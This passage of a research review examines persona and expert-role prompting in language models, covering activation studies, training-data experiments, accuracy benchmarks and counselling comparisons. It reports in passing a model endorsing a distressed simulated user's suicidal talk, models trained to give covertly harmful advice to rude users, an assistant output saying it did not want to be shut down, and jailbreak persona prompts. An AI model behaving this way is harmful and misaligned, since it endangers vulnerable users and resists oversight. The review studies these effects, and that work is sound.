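Zhang and colleagues tried the idea on a persona they call the accountable professional, who asks for missing information, admits when a task can't be done, questions faulty premises and changes position only for good evidence. The same prompt improved a model's results on some tasks, made little difference on others and made several worse. This fits the framework, because a state that helps with one task may hinder another, but it also fits other explanations. Because nobody can observe z directly, they had to score visible choices when they trained a model in the persona, such as whether it asked a question or answered one. Across 12 test settings, the trained model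 did better overall than the prompted one.

### Looking inside the models

If professional roles come from pretraining, base models should already contain traces of them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in *The Assistant Axis*. They began with three post-trained models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, for 1,200 answers per role.

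The researchers discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role. For each role, they then averaged the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. Each average was a position in a space with many dimensions, and they looked for the directions in which the roles differed most.

In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or romantic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional roles, such as reviewer and consultant. In Llama, tutor was among the five roles that lay most clearly towards the professional end. When no role was assigned, the models' default manner was almost at that end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to this default.

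The researchers then pushed the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along the axis, which had been taken from assistant models, while the base models completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards supportive and professional work, such as that of therapists and consultants, and away from religious callings. Since the base models had no training as assistants, this is good evidence that the general character comes from pretraining. It is much weaker evidence about technique, because a base model could associate therapists with kindness without having learned when a therapist stays silent.

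Lu and colleagues also tested 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and researcher. When assigned these roles and asked questions like "Who are you?", the models typically still described themselves as language models that could, for example, provide legal help. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made the models take on the roles more fully, but they then invented personal histories. Qwen, in the role of an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Although the questions were about identity rather than how to do the job, the result suggests that a short professional prompt may mostly produce the Assistant talking about a new subject.

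#### Drift away from the Assistant

Models can also drift from their default persona during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, 100 of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The three models they tested stayed close to their usual position on the axis during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

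The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on how far the model had already strayed. Disclosures of emotional vulnerability moved the models away from the Assistant, while how-to questions kept them near it.

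Some of these conversations went badly. In one, a simulated user who had grown attached to Llama wrote about leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the conversation while keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis, Llama treated the messages as signs of serious distress. In a separate test, which used persona prompts designed to extract harmful answers, the same method cut the rate of such answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

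The models had no role prompt in the simulated conversations, so this is drift from the default persona, not role drift, in which the enacted role moves away from the prescribed one. A model that moves away from the Assistant might in principle move closer to a good counsellor, but Llama's reply shows that it can also move towards dangerous behaviour. Someone who uses a counsellor prompt is likely to send the sort of message that caused the drift. However, the users were simulated, and the three models were much less capable than the leading commercial ones and did no extended reasoning before they answered.

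#### Emotion before and after post-training

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. In one, a table is set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn across from the woman's seat. In all six models, a simple classifier could distinguish almost perfectly, from the model's activations, whether the model was reading one of these scenes or a neutral one.

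Telling which of eight emotions a scene conveyed was harder, and the base models did very slightly better on this task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the smallest model scored 0.954 before post-training and 0.933 after, and the largest scored 0.989 before and 0.987 after.

The sensitivity to emotion that a counsellor needs therefore seems to be present before post-training, at least in small models of one to nine billion parameters. But the classifier's success in detecting grief doesn't show that a model would use that information in a reply, or that the reply would be appropriate.

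### Changing the text to test the cause

Lu et al. and Keeman studied models that had already been trained. They could show that a trait existed before post-training, but not which training text produced it. Testing that requires changing the training text and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments that do this with fine-tuning text. The researchers wrote short stories about people, with no AI in them, and trained models to produce the stories on request. In one set, a helpful character gives good advice until someone insults him, then gives subtly harmful advice. Only 100 of the 6,000 stories contained such an episode.

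After training GPT-4.1 on them, the researchers had another model play a user who asked for advice on new subjects. GPT-4.1 never gave harmful advice when this user stayed polite, but it did in 16% of conversations when the user turned rude, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone.

Models also absorbed attitudes that nobody in the stories stated. In one set, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narration hinted, through posture and gesture, that they disliked the work and preferred comforting people. When trained on these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% when trained on neutral stories and 66% when trained on stories that hinted at the opposite preference.

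In the experiment closest to role prompting, helpful characters began to talk about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters began to talk about crows. The researchers also swapped these quirks, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the ordinary Assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. The pattern reversed when a prompt told the same model to be dismissive, as the mixture formula would lead us to expect. The prompt changed which characters the model resembled, and the model also showed a behaviour of theirs that the prompt never mentioned.

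The resemblance can lie in details few people would think of. In another set of stories, the characters differed only in the university named on their mugs, clothes or diplomas. The Assistant showed the quirk of characters from elite universities 49.6% of the time and that of characters from other universities 21.7% of the time. Someone writing a role prompt is unlikely to foresee every such association it will bring in.

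These experiments show that a model can learn a technique from text about people and use it in a role, but they don't show how much this happens in ordinary training. The stories were concentrated and artificial, and most of the models had already been trained as assistants. When the researchers trained a base model on a mixture closer to real pretraining text, the quirks carried over much less.

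The results also complicate the persona selection model, because a story about a stranger who talks about bees is hardly evidence of what kind of character the Assistant is. *Story Imprinting* suggests instead that a model carries behaviour from one situation to another when it represents the two similarly.

#### Changing the pretraining corpus

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted a short first-person comment into about 10% of the pretraining documents. A marker before each comment identified the speaker as the assistant, who judged the text so far against a written list of values, which they call a constitution. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some only in its last stage and some not at all. All of them then went through the same post-training.

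Models trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution more closely. In moral dilemmas their training had not covered, they put truthfulness and justice first, while the other models favoured learning and creativity. At three billion parameters, they also chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than models trained without comments. The difference was only about two points for smaller models trained on less text.

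In the most convincing test, the researchers removed from the post-training data every example that cited a given article of the constitution. Afterwards, models that had never read the comments did not cite the article, but models that had read them from the start still cited it, at 21% of their usual rate on average. Post-training could not have taught them to do this, so the behaviour came from the pretraining text.

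But post-training still had a large effect. In the dilemmas, the comments helped only when the post-training answers matched the persona in the comments. Minder and colleagues call this "persona binding". They conclude that post-training controls which persona the assistant becomes but can't install values that pretraining didn't teach.

The researchers' evidence doesn't fully support the second half of that conclusion. They post-trained the models on 300,000 example conversations but didn't use reinforcement learning, on which developers now spend heavily, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the binding would persist after it. They also measured values rather than techniques. Such small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely, so the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers.

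In one of their smaller tests, third-person comments barely improved how well the models followed the constitution. In *Story Imprinting*, by contrast, third-person stories readily changed behaviour. The results may be compatible, since the models differed greatly in size and the text came at different stages of training. But the results leave it unclear how much a textbook's description of counselling contributes to the way a model counsels.

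### Tracing a behaviour back to documents

In both sets of experiments, the researchers deliberately introduced a behaviour and then checked whether it appeared. Finding the origin of a technique that a model already uses would require tracing a reply back to the training documents that influenced it.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues tried to trace model outputs to training documents using influence functions, which estimate how much an output would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. One output they studied was an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. According to *Story Imprinting*, one of the most influential documents for that output was about a human struggling to survive in the desert. If the estimate is right, a model can draw on text about a human whose situation only loosely resembles its own.

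*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a later method that works for style as well as facts. It adjusts one version of a model to make an output more likely and another to make it less likely, then compares how well the two versions predict each training sample.

Such results need careful checking. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a behaviour in a small model, so that its cause was known, and then tested whether tracing methods could find that cause. Ranking training steps by the size of the change they made, while ignoring the behaviour, did more than four times better than chance. In two of three runs, this ranking matched or beat the best method designed for the purpose. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that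 relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that people could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

A counselling technique would probably be harder than a fact to trace to particular training texts. Thousands of leaflets, articles and novels mention breathing exercises, so each may have contributed very little to a model's tendency to suggest them.

### Habits from post-training

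Post-training could account for many of the same techniques. If raters preferred complete, well-organised and encouraging replies, a model that tends to offer five tips when playing a counsellor may do so more because of their ratings than because of the advice columns it was trained on.

The persuasion audit by Poungpeth and colleagues gives this explanation some support. The models relied far more on logical appeals than the Reddit comments did, whereas models that copied what people write on a topic should use a mix of techniques similar to the human one.

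This is suggestive but not decisive, because a question about gluten could also lead a model to draw on encyclopedias, textbooks and health leaflets, which explain things step by step and seldom tell personal stories. In the formula's terms, the models may have copied human writing faithfully while giving forums a low weight.

The assistant's manner may come partly from pretraining. Pretraining data now includes information about earlier chatbots, and Marks and colleagues think this influences the personas of current assistants. A model could therefore have learned to sound like an AI assistant before its developer began to train it as one.

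In a better test, researchers would post-train two copies of one base model differently, for example one on short, questioning answers and the other on long, structured answers. They would then give both copies the same counsellor prompt. Techniques that appeared in both would be more likely to come from pretraining, while differences would suggest an effect of post-training.

Until someone runs such a test, the most likely explanation is that pretraining supplies most of the techniques and post-training strongly affects which of them a model uses. The experiments by Minder and colleagues fit this explanation well, because the planted values came from the corpus but showed up in the dilemmas only with suitable post-training. But the experiments tested values in small models, so extending the results to the techniques of a commercial model is a guess.

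### The written image of a role

To the extent that techniques come from text, a role prompt produces the role as it appears in writing. How closely this matches the real work depends on the occupation. Programmers write code, so a model can learn from millions of examples of their actual work. Counsellors work mostly through speech, in private, and part of their skill lies in timing and silence. Much of the writing on counselling describes it rather than records it, such as textbooks with tidy sample dialogues or novels that include a breakthrough but leave out the forty minutes of conversation before it.

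Such text contains plenty of evidence of how counsellors sound but little of how they get through an unproductive session. A model trained on it would therefore learn to sound like a counsellor more readily than to do a counsellor's work. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the model might select the right persona but have too little training material to realise it.

Text that is rare in the corpus can still affect behaviour. In *Story Imprinting*, 100 stories out of 6,000 were enough to change a model's behaviour in the situation they described. A modest number of good session transcripts might likewise have an effect if the prompt pointed to them clearly enough.

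A technique learned from text can still suit the role. Human counsellors learn partly from books, and the facts and arguments that worked so well in the persuasion experiments are what writing preserves best. A breathing exercise that a model learned from magazine articles may still help the woman who has hardly slept for two weeks, if the model also responds to her remark that she sees little point in anything.

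## Does telling a model it is an expert make its answers more accurate?

Many questions people ask experts have known answers, so researchers can check whether an expert role makes a model more accurate or only makes it sound more expert.

It is reasonable to expect the role to help, because pretraining text contains good and bad answers to the same question. For example, a textbook explains that antibiotics don't work on a cold, while someone on a forum says they cured his. A prompt such as "You are an experienced doctor" fits the textbook's answer better, so a model that has learned both answers should give the right one more often.

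But post-training already rewards correct answers, so an ordinary assistant may gain little from being told it is an expert. Lu and colleagues found that the default manner of the models they studied was already close to that of professional roles. The prompt also contains no facts, so telling a model "You are a chemist" won't give it a solvent's boiling point that it never learned. The role might even make answers less accurate if it shifts the model's effort from the answer to terminology and caveats.

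### Early findings

Studies from 2023 and 2024 conflict, as Kassis recounts in *Scientific Agents* (2026). Xu and colleagues wrote a detailed description of an expert for each question, and a language model used as a judge rated the resulting answers more highly. Salewski and colleagues found that a role that matched the question's subject worked better than a role in another subject. Zheng and colleagues found that roles produced no systematic gain in accuracy on factual questions.

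Differences in design may explain some of the conflict. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve a model's performance. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI's models, and some, including the one by Salewski and colleagues, had not tested a model without a role for comparison. Without that comparison, Salewski and colleagues' result could mean either that the right role helps or that the wrong one hurts.

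*Playing Pretend*, a 2025 Wharton School report by Basil and colleagues, states in its subtitle that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. According to Kassis, the team tested six models on two sets of difficult exam questions and saw no consistent benefit from expert roles.

### Expert roles and irrelevant details

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran their own tests on nine models with public weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The models answered 27 sets of questions with checkable answers, covering mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Some expert roles, such as "expert in math", stayed the same for a whole set. Another model wrote the rest to fit each question at three levels of specialisation, for example an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation.

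The role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the sets, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best with moderately specialised experts, which improved its accuracy in 37% of the sets and significantly harmed it in none. With the most specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse in 22% of the sets and improved in only half as many. Across all the models, the more specialised roles written for each question brought a significant gain, but the fixed roles did not.

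These gains were small, at about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy for each step up in specialisation. Some of the gain may not have come from expertise, because a role such as "expert in properties of the ceiling function" also hints at what the question is testing. Someone who writes one role prompt for a whole service can't give such hints.

The researchers also tried twelve names and six favourite colours, details that should make no difference. In 14% to 59% of the sets, depending on the model, the worst-performing name or colour scored significantly differently from no persona, usually lower. The largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. These results exaggerate the effect of a typical name or colour because they use the worst of each group, but the average drop across all the names and colours was still significant.

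If mentioning a favourite colour in the prompt can change a model's algebra score, a higher score under an expert role doesn't show that the expertise caused the improvement. Researchers also need to test the model with other text in place of the role.

### Five prompts for the same questions

Kassis made this kind of comparison with Scientific Agents, a public collection of 503 profiles of scientific and engineering professions. Each profile opens with a role sentence, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician", and then describes the profession's workflows, tools, common mistakes and reporting standards, typically in about 2,500 words. Kassis works for K-Dense, the organisation that created the profiles, so had no obvious incentive to find that they don't help.

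Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered questions from nine science tests under five system prompts, and a program marked the answers by fixed rules. Kassis sampled 4,531 questions and analysed the 4,488 that the model responded to under all five prompts. Each question was matched by subject to one of the profiles, 100 of which were used. A question about neurology, for example, came with the neurologist's profile.

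| System prompt | What it contains | Average accuracy on nine tests | Correct at first attempt on SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 72.7% | 54.0% |
| Role sentence | Only the first sentence of the matched profile | 72.5% | 63.7% |
| General guide | Advice on scientific rigour for any field | 73.0% | 72.2% |
| Unrelated profile | The full profile of a profession in another domain | 72.4% | 71.9% |
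| Matched profile | The full profile of the fitting profession | 72.1% | 71.6% |

(The third column is a simple average of the scores that Kassis reports for each test.)

The matched profile scored 0.6 percentage points below the minimal prompt, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. An average gain of even half a point is therefore unlikely on these tests. None of the nine tests showed a clear improvement. On medical questions, the profile scored 2.2 points lower, but the difference was not significant after Kassis corrected for the number of comparisons.

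The role sentence is the closest of the five to an ordinary role prompt. Its average was within 0.2 points of the minimal prompt's, so naming the profession made almost no difference to accuracy.

#### What the controls rule out

Suppose the matched profile had raised accuracy by five points. If the role sentence had done equally well, naming the profession would have been enough, and the other 2,500 words would have been unnecessary. If the general guide had done equally well, the gain could have come from advice such as checking units and considering rival explanations, without any knowledge of the field. However, the guide also gives the model a role, since it begins by telling it that it is an experienced research scientist.

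The unrelated profile is a control for length and format. For questions on thermodynamics, the matched profile described a statistical physicist, and the unrelated one, of similar length, described a glaciologist. If both had helped equally, knowledge of statistical physics would have been an unlikely reason. Kassis cautions that the prompts differ in several ways at once, so no comparison isolates the effect of any one difference.

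These controls proved useful on SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions from 40 specialised subfields. On the first attempt, the model answered 71.6% of the questions correctly with the matched profile and 54.0% with the minimal prompt. Someone comparing only those two prompts might have attributed the 17.6-point difference to expertise.

But the unrelated profile and the general guide did just as well as the matched profile. The minimal prompt scored badly because 27.9% of its requests failed with an error from the model's provider, compared with about 1% for the three long prompts. After Kassis repeated the failed requests, accuracy was 71.4% with the minimal prompt and 72.2% with the matched profile. The advantage therefore came from the prompt's length or format, which reduced the number of failed requests but did not make the answers more accurate.

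Nobody knows why longer prompts failed less often. Kassis suggests they may change how the provider's system handles requests when it is busy. Length may not fully explain this, since the role sentence alone roughly halved the failure rate to 14.3%.

#### More work for the same answers

With the matched profile, the model produced 1.5 to 2.3 times as much text, including its reasoning, and each successful request cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. The general guide and the unrelated profile raised costs by similar amounts, while the role sentence added little.

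On a part of SuperGPQA that Kassis ran three times, the model's reasoning typically took about 600 tokens (pieces of text) per question with the minimal prompt and about 1,300 with the matched profile. The extra reasoning didn't lead to noticeably more correct answers.

### Expert roles in work with tools

A profile full of practical advice might be more useful when the model has practical work to do. Kassis tested this on 60 problems from BioMysteryBench, in which a model has to analyse anonymised biological data to answer a question. Gemini could run programs, edit files and install software. It attempted each problem three times with the bioinformatician's profile and three times with the minimal prompt.

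The model solved 46.7% of the problems with the profile and 56.7% without it, a loss of ten points (95% interval 3.3 to 16.7). The loss was 11.7 points in the first run, 18.3 in the second and zero in the third.

Much of the loss came from the limits of 35 minutes and 600,000 tokens per attempt. The model hit one of these limits in 88 of 180 attempts with the profile and 61 of 180 without it. The model rereads the system prompt at every step, so a typical profile of 4,800 tokens would use about 100,000 tokens over 20 steps, roughly the difference in token use that Kassis measured in the first run.

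Among attempts in that run that finished within the limits, 87.9% succeeded with the profile and 87.8% without it. The model didn't necessarily reason equally well in both cases, because the prompt affected which attempts finished. Some attempts may also have inherited software or files from earlier ones. The experiment shows that a long profile can be a disadvantage when resources are limited, but it provides little evidence about a one-sentence role, which Kassis didn't test on these problems.

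### Larger losses in smaller models

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a much larger loss on a knowledge test. They studied six models. Five had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the sixth, Mixtral, combines several networks of about that size. They wrote twelve roles, including a mathematics expert, a writing expert and a "safety monitor". Each role had three versions of different lengths, from about five to 150 tokens.

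The knowledge test was MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In the paper's main example, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest version of the role and 66.3% with the longest. The table gives fuller results for the five small models, with and without a role suited to the task. Another model scored writing and extraction (picking information out of a text) from 1 to 10.

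| Model | MMLU accuracy | Writing | Extraction | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.20 → 7.30 | 6.15 → 6.35 | 60.3% → 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.05 → 7.45 | 8.98 → 6.25 | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.35 → 7.20 | 5.55 → 7.20 | 52.9% → 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% → 50.5% | 7.95 → 7.70 | 7.61 → 6.80 | 0.0% → 0.1% |
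| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% → 34.4% | 7.60 → 6.25 | 7.00 → 6.90 | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues argue that giving a model a role strengthens what it learned in post-training, such as format, tone and refusing harmful requests, but interferes with its use of facts and reasoning learned in pretraining. In their example, a model was asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least three. It correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a mathematician.

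The table supports only part of this account. Accuracy on MMLU fell in every model, but writing scores improved in only one of the five models and extraction scores in two. The paper's main example, a gain of 0.65 points for extraction, is far from typical. Each of these categories also had only ten questions, so small differences mean little. The account is also somewhat flexible, because the researchers class reasoning as a pretraining ability when mathematics scores fall, but credit better formatting when scores in the reasoning category rise.

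#### Forgotten facts or a disturbed test?

Some of the loss on MMLU may come from the way the researchers scored it. They took each model's choice to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability, without having it write out an answer.

In the social sciences, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers used their "helpful assistant" role there as a substitute for a social scientist. A model that had only lost access to the facts should score about 25%, so the lower score suggests that the prompt made Llama favour certain letters whatever the question. Kassis found a much smaller loss, perhaps partly because Gemini could reason and write before it answered.

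#### Stronger refusals

The results for refusals are more consistent. The full safety-monitor role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The shortest version, "You are a safety monitor", produced about half of that gain. These tests count refusals of harmful requests, so they can't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones.

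The two R1 models refused almost nothing, with or without the role. Their developers had trained them further on examples of reasoning, and Hu and colleagues think this removed the models' tendency to refuse. If so, a role can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't restore one that training has removed.

The researchers then tried to keep the benefits of roles without the losses, using a method called PRISM. It trains a small addition to the model on answers that were better with a role, and trains a switch that controls when the addition is used. For Qwen2.5-7B, this kept accuracy on MMLU at 71.7% and raised the average conversation score from 7.56 to 7.76. PRISM is a form of training, so it doesn't show what a prompt alone can do, but it suggests that a role is more useful when the model applies it selectively.

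### What an expert role changes

Many people who use an expert prompt want advice or an explanation rather than an answer to a multiple-choice question. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions, such as whether chest pain when climbing stairs is a cause for worry. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced them. The table compares three of the prompts. For the last prompt in the table, a search and a second model selected the most suitable of 38 detailed roles.

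| Quality | No role | Short expert role | Selected detailed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |

The roles barely changed the accuracy of the answers, but made them seem more expert and less clear. Answers given with detailed roles were also much longer, and Xiao and colleagues noticed more specialist terms, caveats and structured recommendations in them.

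This trade-off suited some questions better than others. When people wanted advice, the selected roles had a slightly higher average score across all six qualities than no role, at 4.40 against 4.38. For explanations of concepts, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, no role scored higher, at 4.44 against 4.32. Someone with chest pain may benefit from a more cautious answer, but the extra caveats may only confuse a student.

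These scores also come from a model judge, which may give higher scores to answers just for being long or using professional vocabulary. If it does, part of the measured gain in depth may not be real. The loss of clarity is harder to explain this way, since such a bias would be expected to hide it.

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different setups. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found gains mainly when another model had written a specialised role for each question. Kassis used broader profiles with a newer model that could reason before answering, and found almost no difference in accuracy. Hu and colleagues found clear losses in small models when they scored only the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters.

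The best explanation for these results is that a role changes the form and emphasis of an answer, and how readily the model refuses, but adds no knowledge to the model. It may still affect whether the model uses the knowledge it has. Llama-3.1-70B's gains with specialised experts suggest that a role can sometimes help with this, but the role interfered when the model made the mistake about the dice. Nobody can reliably predict from a role's wording whether it will help or hurt, as the effect of names and colours shows.

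An expert role can therefore make an answer more convincing without making it more accurate. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that such roles may lead users to overestimate a model's reliability. If a health service adds "You are an experienced cardiologist" to its prompt, patients may trust the answers more even though the answers are no more likely to be right.

### What nobody has tested yet

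The best evidence on accuracy comes from questions that a program can mark. Kassis acknowledges that such marking can't show whether a model has planned an experiment well, reviewed a study's methods thoroughly or explained something clearly. Researchers don't yet know how the profiles affect designing studies and synthesising scientific literature, or how giving a model only the parts of a profile relevant to its task would affect its work. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also left creative writing and developing research ideas for later work.

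Xiao and colleagues tested open-ended answers, but they used one small model and invented questions, and no human experts marked the results. A stronger test would ask specialists to mark research plans without knowing which of Kassis's five prompts had produced them. The same method would suit other role prompts. A chemist's profile might lead a model to include a control experiment it would otherwise omit, and a multiple-choice test would not detect that improvement.

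## Does a model told to counsel do what counsellors do?

Researchers mostly judge a model told to counsel by comparing its conversations with those of human supporters, because a program can't mark counselling the way it can mark a science test. The result depends on which supporters they choose.

### What human supporters do

Suppose a man says he wants to be a patient father, but also says he shouts at his children after drinking. A counsellor might ask what those evenings are like for him. A motivational interviewer might repeat his two statements together and let him draw the conclusion. A peer supporter who has had the same problem might tell him how they themselves stopped.

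Ting and colleagues labelled 7,515 support conversations from 13 datasets in English, Chinese and Japanese to measure such differences. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to label each of the supporter's turns for how the supporter responded and for the kind of help. "Nurturant" help attends to feelings and self-worth, while "action-facilitating" help gives the person something to act on. The two labels combine into eight "role states".

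| How the supporter responds | Nurturant | Action-facilitating |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | Exploring | Suggesting |
| Repeats back | Reflecting | Formulating |
| Acknowledges | Affirming | Relating |
| Advises | Reframing | Directing |

Asking a woman what her sister's remark meant to her would be exploring, and telling her to phone her sister would be directing. Formulating and relating were so rare that the researchers dropped them from the analysis.

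In conversations between people, counsellors explored in 49.1% of their turns and reflected in 21.5%. Motivational interviewers explored (36.4%) and reflected (35.9%) about equally often. Peer supporters affirmed most often (41.8%) and directed in 16.5% of turns. These figures describe what people did, which may not be best practice. Many of the conversations were role-plays, and much of the peer support came from online workers, some trained for the task.

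### Comparing models with good and poor therapy

An average of human counsellors' behaviour includes their bad sessions. To account for this, the BOLT method in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses 259 motivational interviewing sessions that earlier researchers had sorted by quality, 155 high and 104 low.

The researchers used a prompt close to an ordinary role prompt, based on ones that people had shared in mental health forums on Reddit. They told the model to act as a professional therapist, offer evidence-based therapy and keep to a conversational style, with small changes for motivational interviewing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 wrote single replies within real sessions and held whole conversations with a client simulated by GPT-4.

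A GPT-based classifier then looked for 13 techniques in each reply:

- six kinds of reflection, on the client's needs, emotions, values, strengths, conflicts and the consequences of their behaviour
- three kinds of open question, about experiences, perspectives and emotions
- two kinds of solution, namely problem-solving and planning
- normalising, which includes reassurance and telling clients that their feelings are understandable
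- psychoeducation, or explaining symptoms and treatments

Questions about experiences were 9.9 percentage points more common in the good human sessions than in the poor ones, and reflection on emotions was 8.3 points more common. Problem-solving was 9.2 points less common.

The models offered far more solutions than human therapists did. GPT-4 used problem-solving 31.9 points more often than the average human therapist, and 27.3 points more often than therapists in the poor sessions. When clients shared negative emotions, GPT-4 was still 18.1 points above the human average. Most of the models also asked fewer questions about experiences and emotions.

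Yet all four models reflected on clients' emotions, needs and strengths more than the average human therapist, whereas therapists in poor sessions did not. The models reflected on needs and strengths more than even the therapists in good sessions, and Chiu and colleagues doubt that so much reflection is desirable. If the woman who has quarrelled with her sister wrote to such a model, it might well name her hurt and praise her patience, then propose three ways to settle the quarrel.

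Chiu and colleagues suspect that post-training is responsible, because it rewards replies that look helpful straight away. They didn't test this, but they did show that instructions could partly override the habit. When they told GPT-4 to focus less on offering solutions, its problem-solving rate fell from 47.6% to 26.5%. Telling it to ask more questions about experiences raised the rate of those questions from 29.9% to 57.0%. Such instructions worked less reliably with the other models. GPT-3.5's problem-solving rate, for example, fell only from 40.1% to 39.2%.

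These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The classifier was also rough, scoring 57.7% on a measure that penalises both missed techniques and false alarms, compared with 14.1% for random labels. It recorded which techniques a model used and when, but not how skilfully, so a reflection that misread the client would have counted the same as a perceptive one.

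### A narrower range of behaviour

Ting and colleagues found a different pattern. The AI supporters in their data mostly explored, and did much less of nearly everything else.

They express the difference as odds ratios. The human counsellors' figures of 21.5% reflecting and 49.1% exploring amount to about 44 reflecting turns for every 100 exploring turns, so the odds of reflecting rather than exploring are 0.44. The odds ratio compares these odds between two groups:

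odds ratio = (AI reflecting ÷ AI exploring) ÷ (human reflecting ÷ human exploring)

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. For reflecting it was 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.11. Applied to the human counsellors' figures, this gives only about four reflecting turns per 100 exploring turns. (The published ratio also adjusts for the kind of support, the length of the turn, its position in the conversation, and whether the person seeking help was real.)

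The ratio falls when a model reflects less, but also when it explores more. It therefore doesn't quite mean that AI supporters reflect in fewer than a tenth as many turns as people, which is how the paper describes it.

The ratios for the other role states were 0.33 for affirming, 0.55 for directing and 0.64 for reframing. Suggesting, at 1.22, did not differ significantly from the human rate.

AI supporters also changed their approach less often than human ones. When two people talked, the supporter switched role state in 62% of consecutive pairs of turns, compared with 36% when an AI supported a person and 52% when two AIs talked. At those rates, a human supporter stays in one state for about 1.6 turns on average, and an AI supporting a person for about 2.8. Less switching can mean that a supporter isn't adapting to the client, as when it keeps exploring after the client has asked for help,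 but it can also be appropriate, since a client may need three questions in a row.

#### How much of the gap comes from the labels?

The two studies seem to contradict each other. Chiu and colleagues found that models reflect more than people do, give too much advice and ask too few questions, whereas Ting and colleagues found that models ask many questions and hardly reflect.

Part of the explanation may be that a reply could get several labels in BOLT, but only one of the four ways of responding in the later study. Suppose a model answers the woman, "It sounds as if your sister has hurt you more than once. What happened last time?" BOLT could count both a reflection and a question. The later study would probably count the reply only as asking, because when a reply repeats two or more details and then asks something new, the classifier's instructions base the label on the client's next message.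 If the client answers the question, as people usually do, the reply counts as asking.

The rules also affect how much advice is counted. The classifier applies the first rule that fits, and it checks for an exploratory question before it checks for advice. A reply that makes three suggestions and ends with "How did you feel when she said that?" could therefore count as asking rather than advising.

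When labelling turns by hand, Ting and colleagues noticed that human turns tended to be simpler, while a typical AI turn combined a reflection, an acknowledgement and a question. The single label would therefore hide far more reflection in the AI's turns than in the human ones.

The rule is sensible because people tend to respond to the question and ignore the reflection before it, so the reflection may do little. A counsellor who reflects and then waits gives the client a chance to correct the reflection or add to it. The 0.09 may therefore mean that models rarely reflect *and stop*, which would be a real difference from human counsellors, though a smaller one than hardly reflecting at all. The classifier tagged every move within a turn before choosing the turn's label, so counting those tags would show how much of the gap the rule creates.

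#### Who was talking to whom

None of the study's three counselling datasets contains an AI counsellor talking with a human client. Models play both parts in two of them. The third, which the paper classes as human–AI, contains real counsellors' words and client lines rewritten by a model. If the 36% switching rate includes the 700 conversations from this dataset, it partly describes human counsellors.

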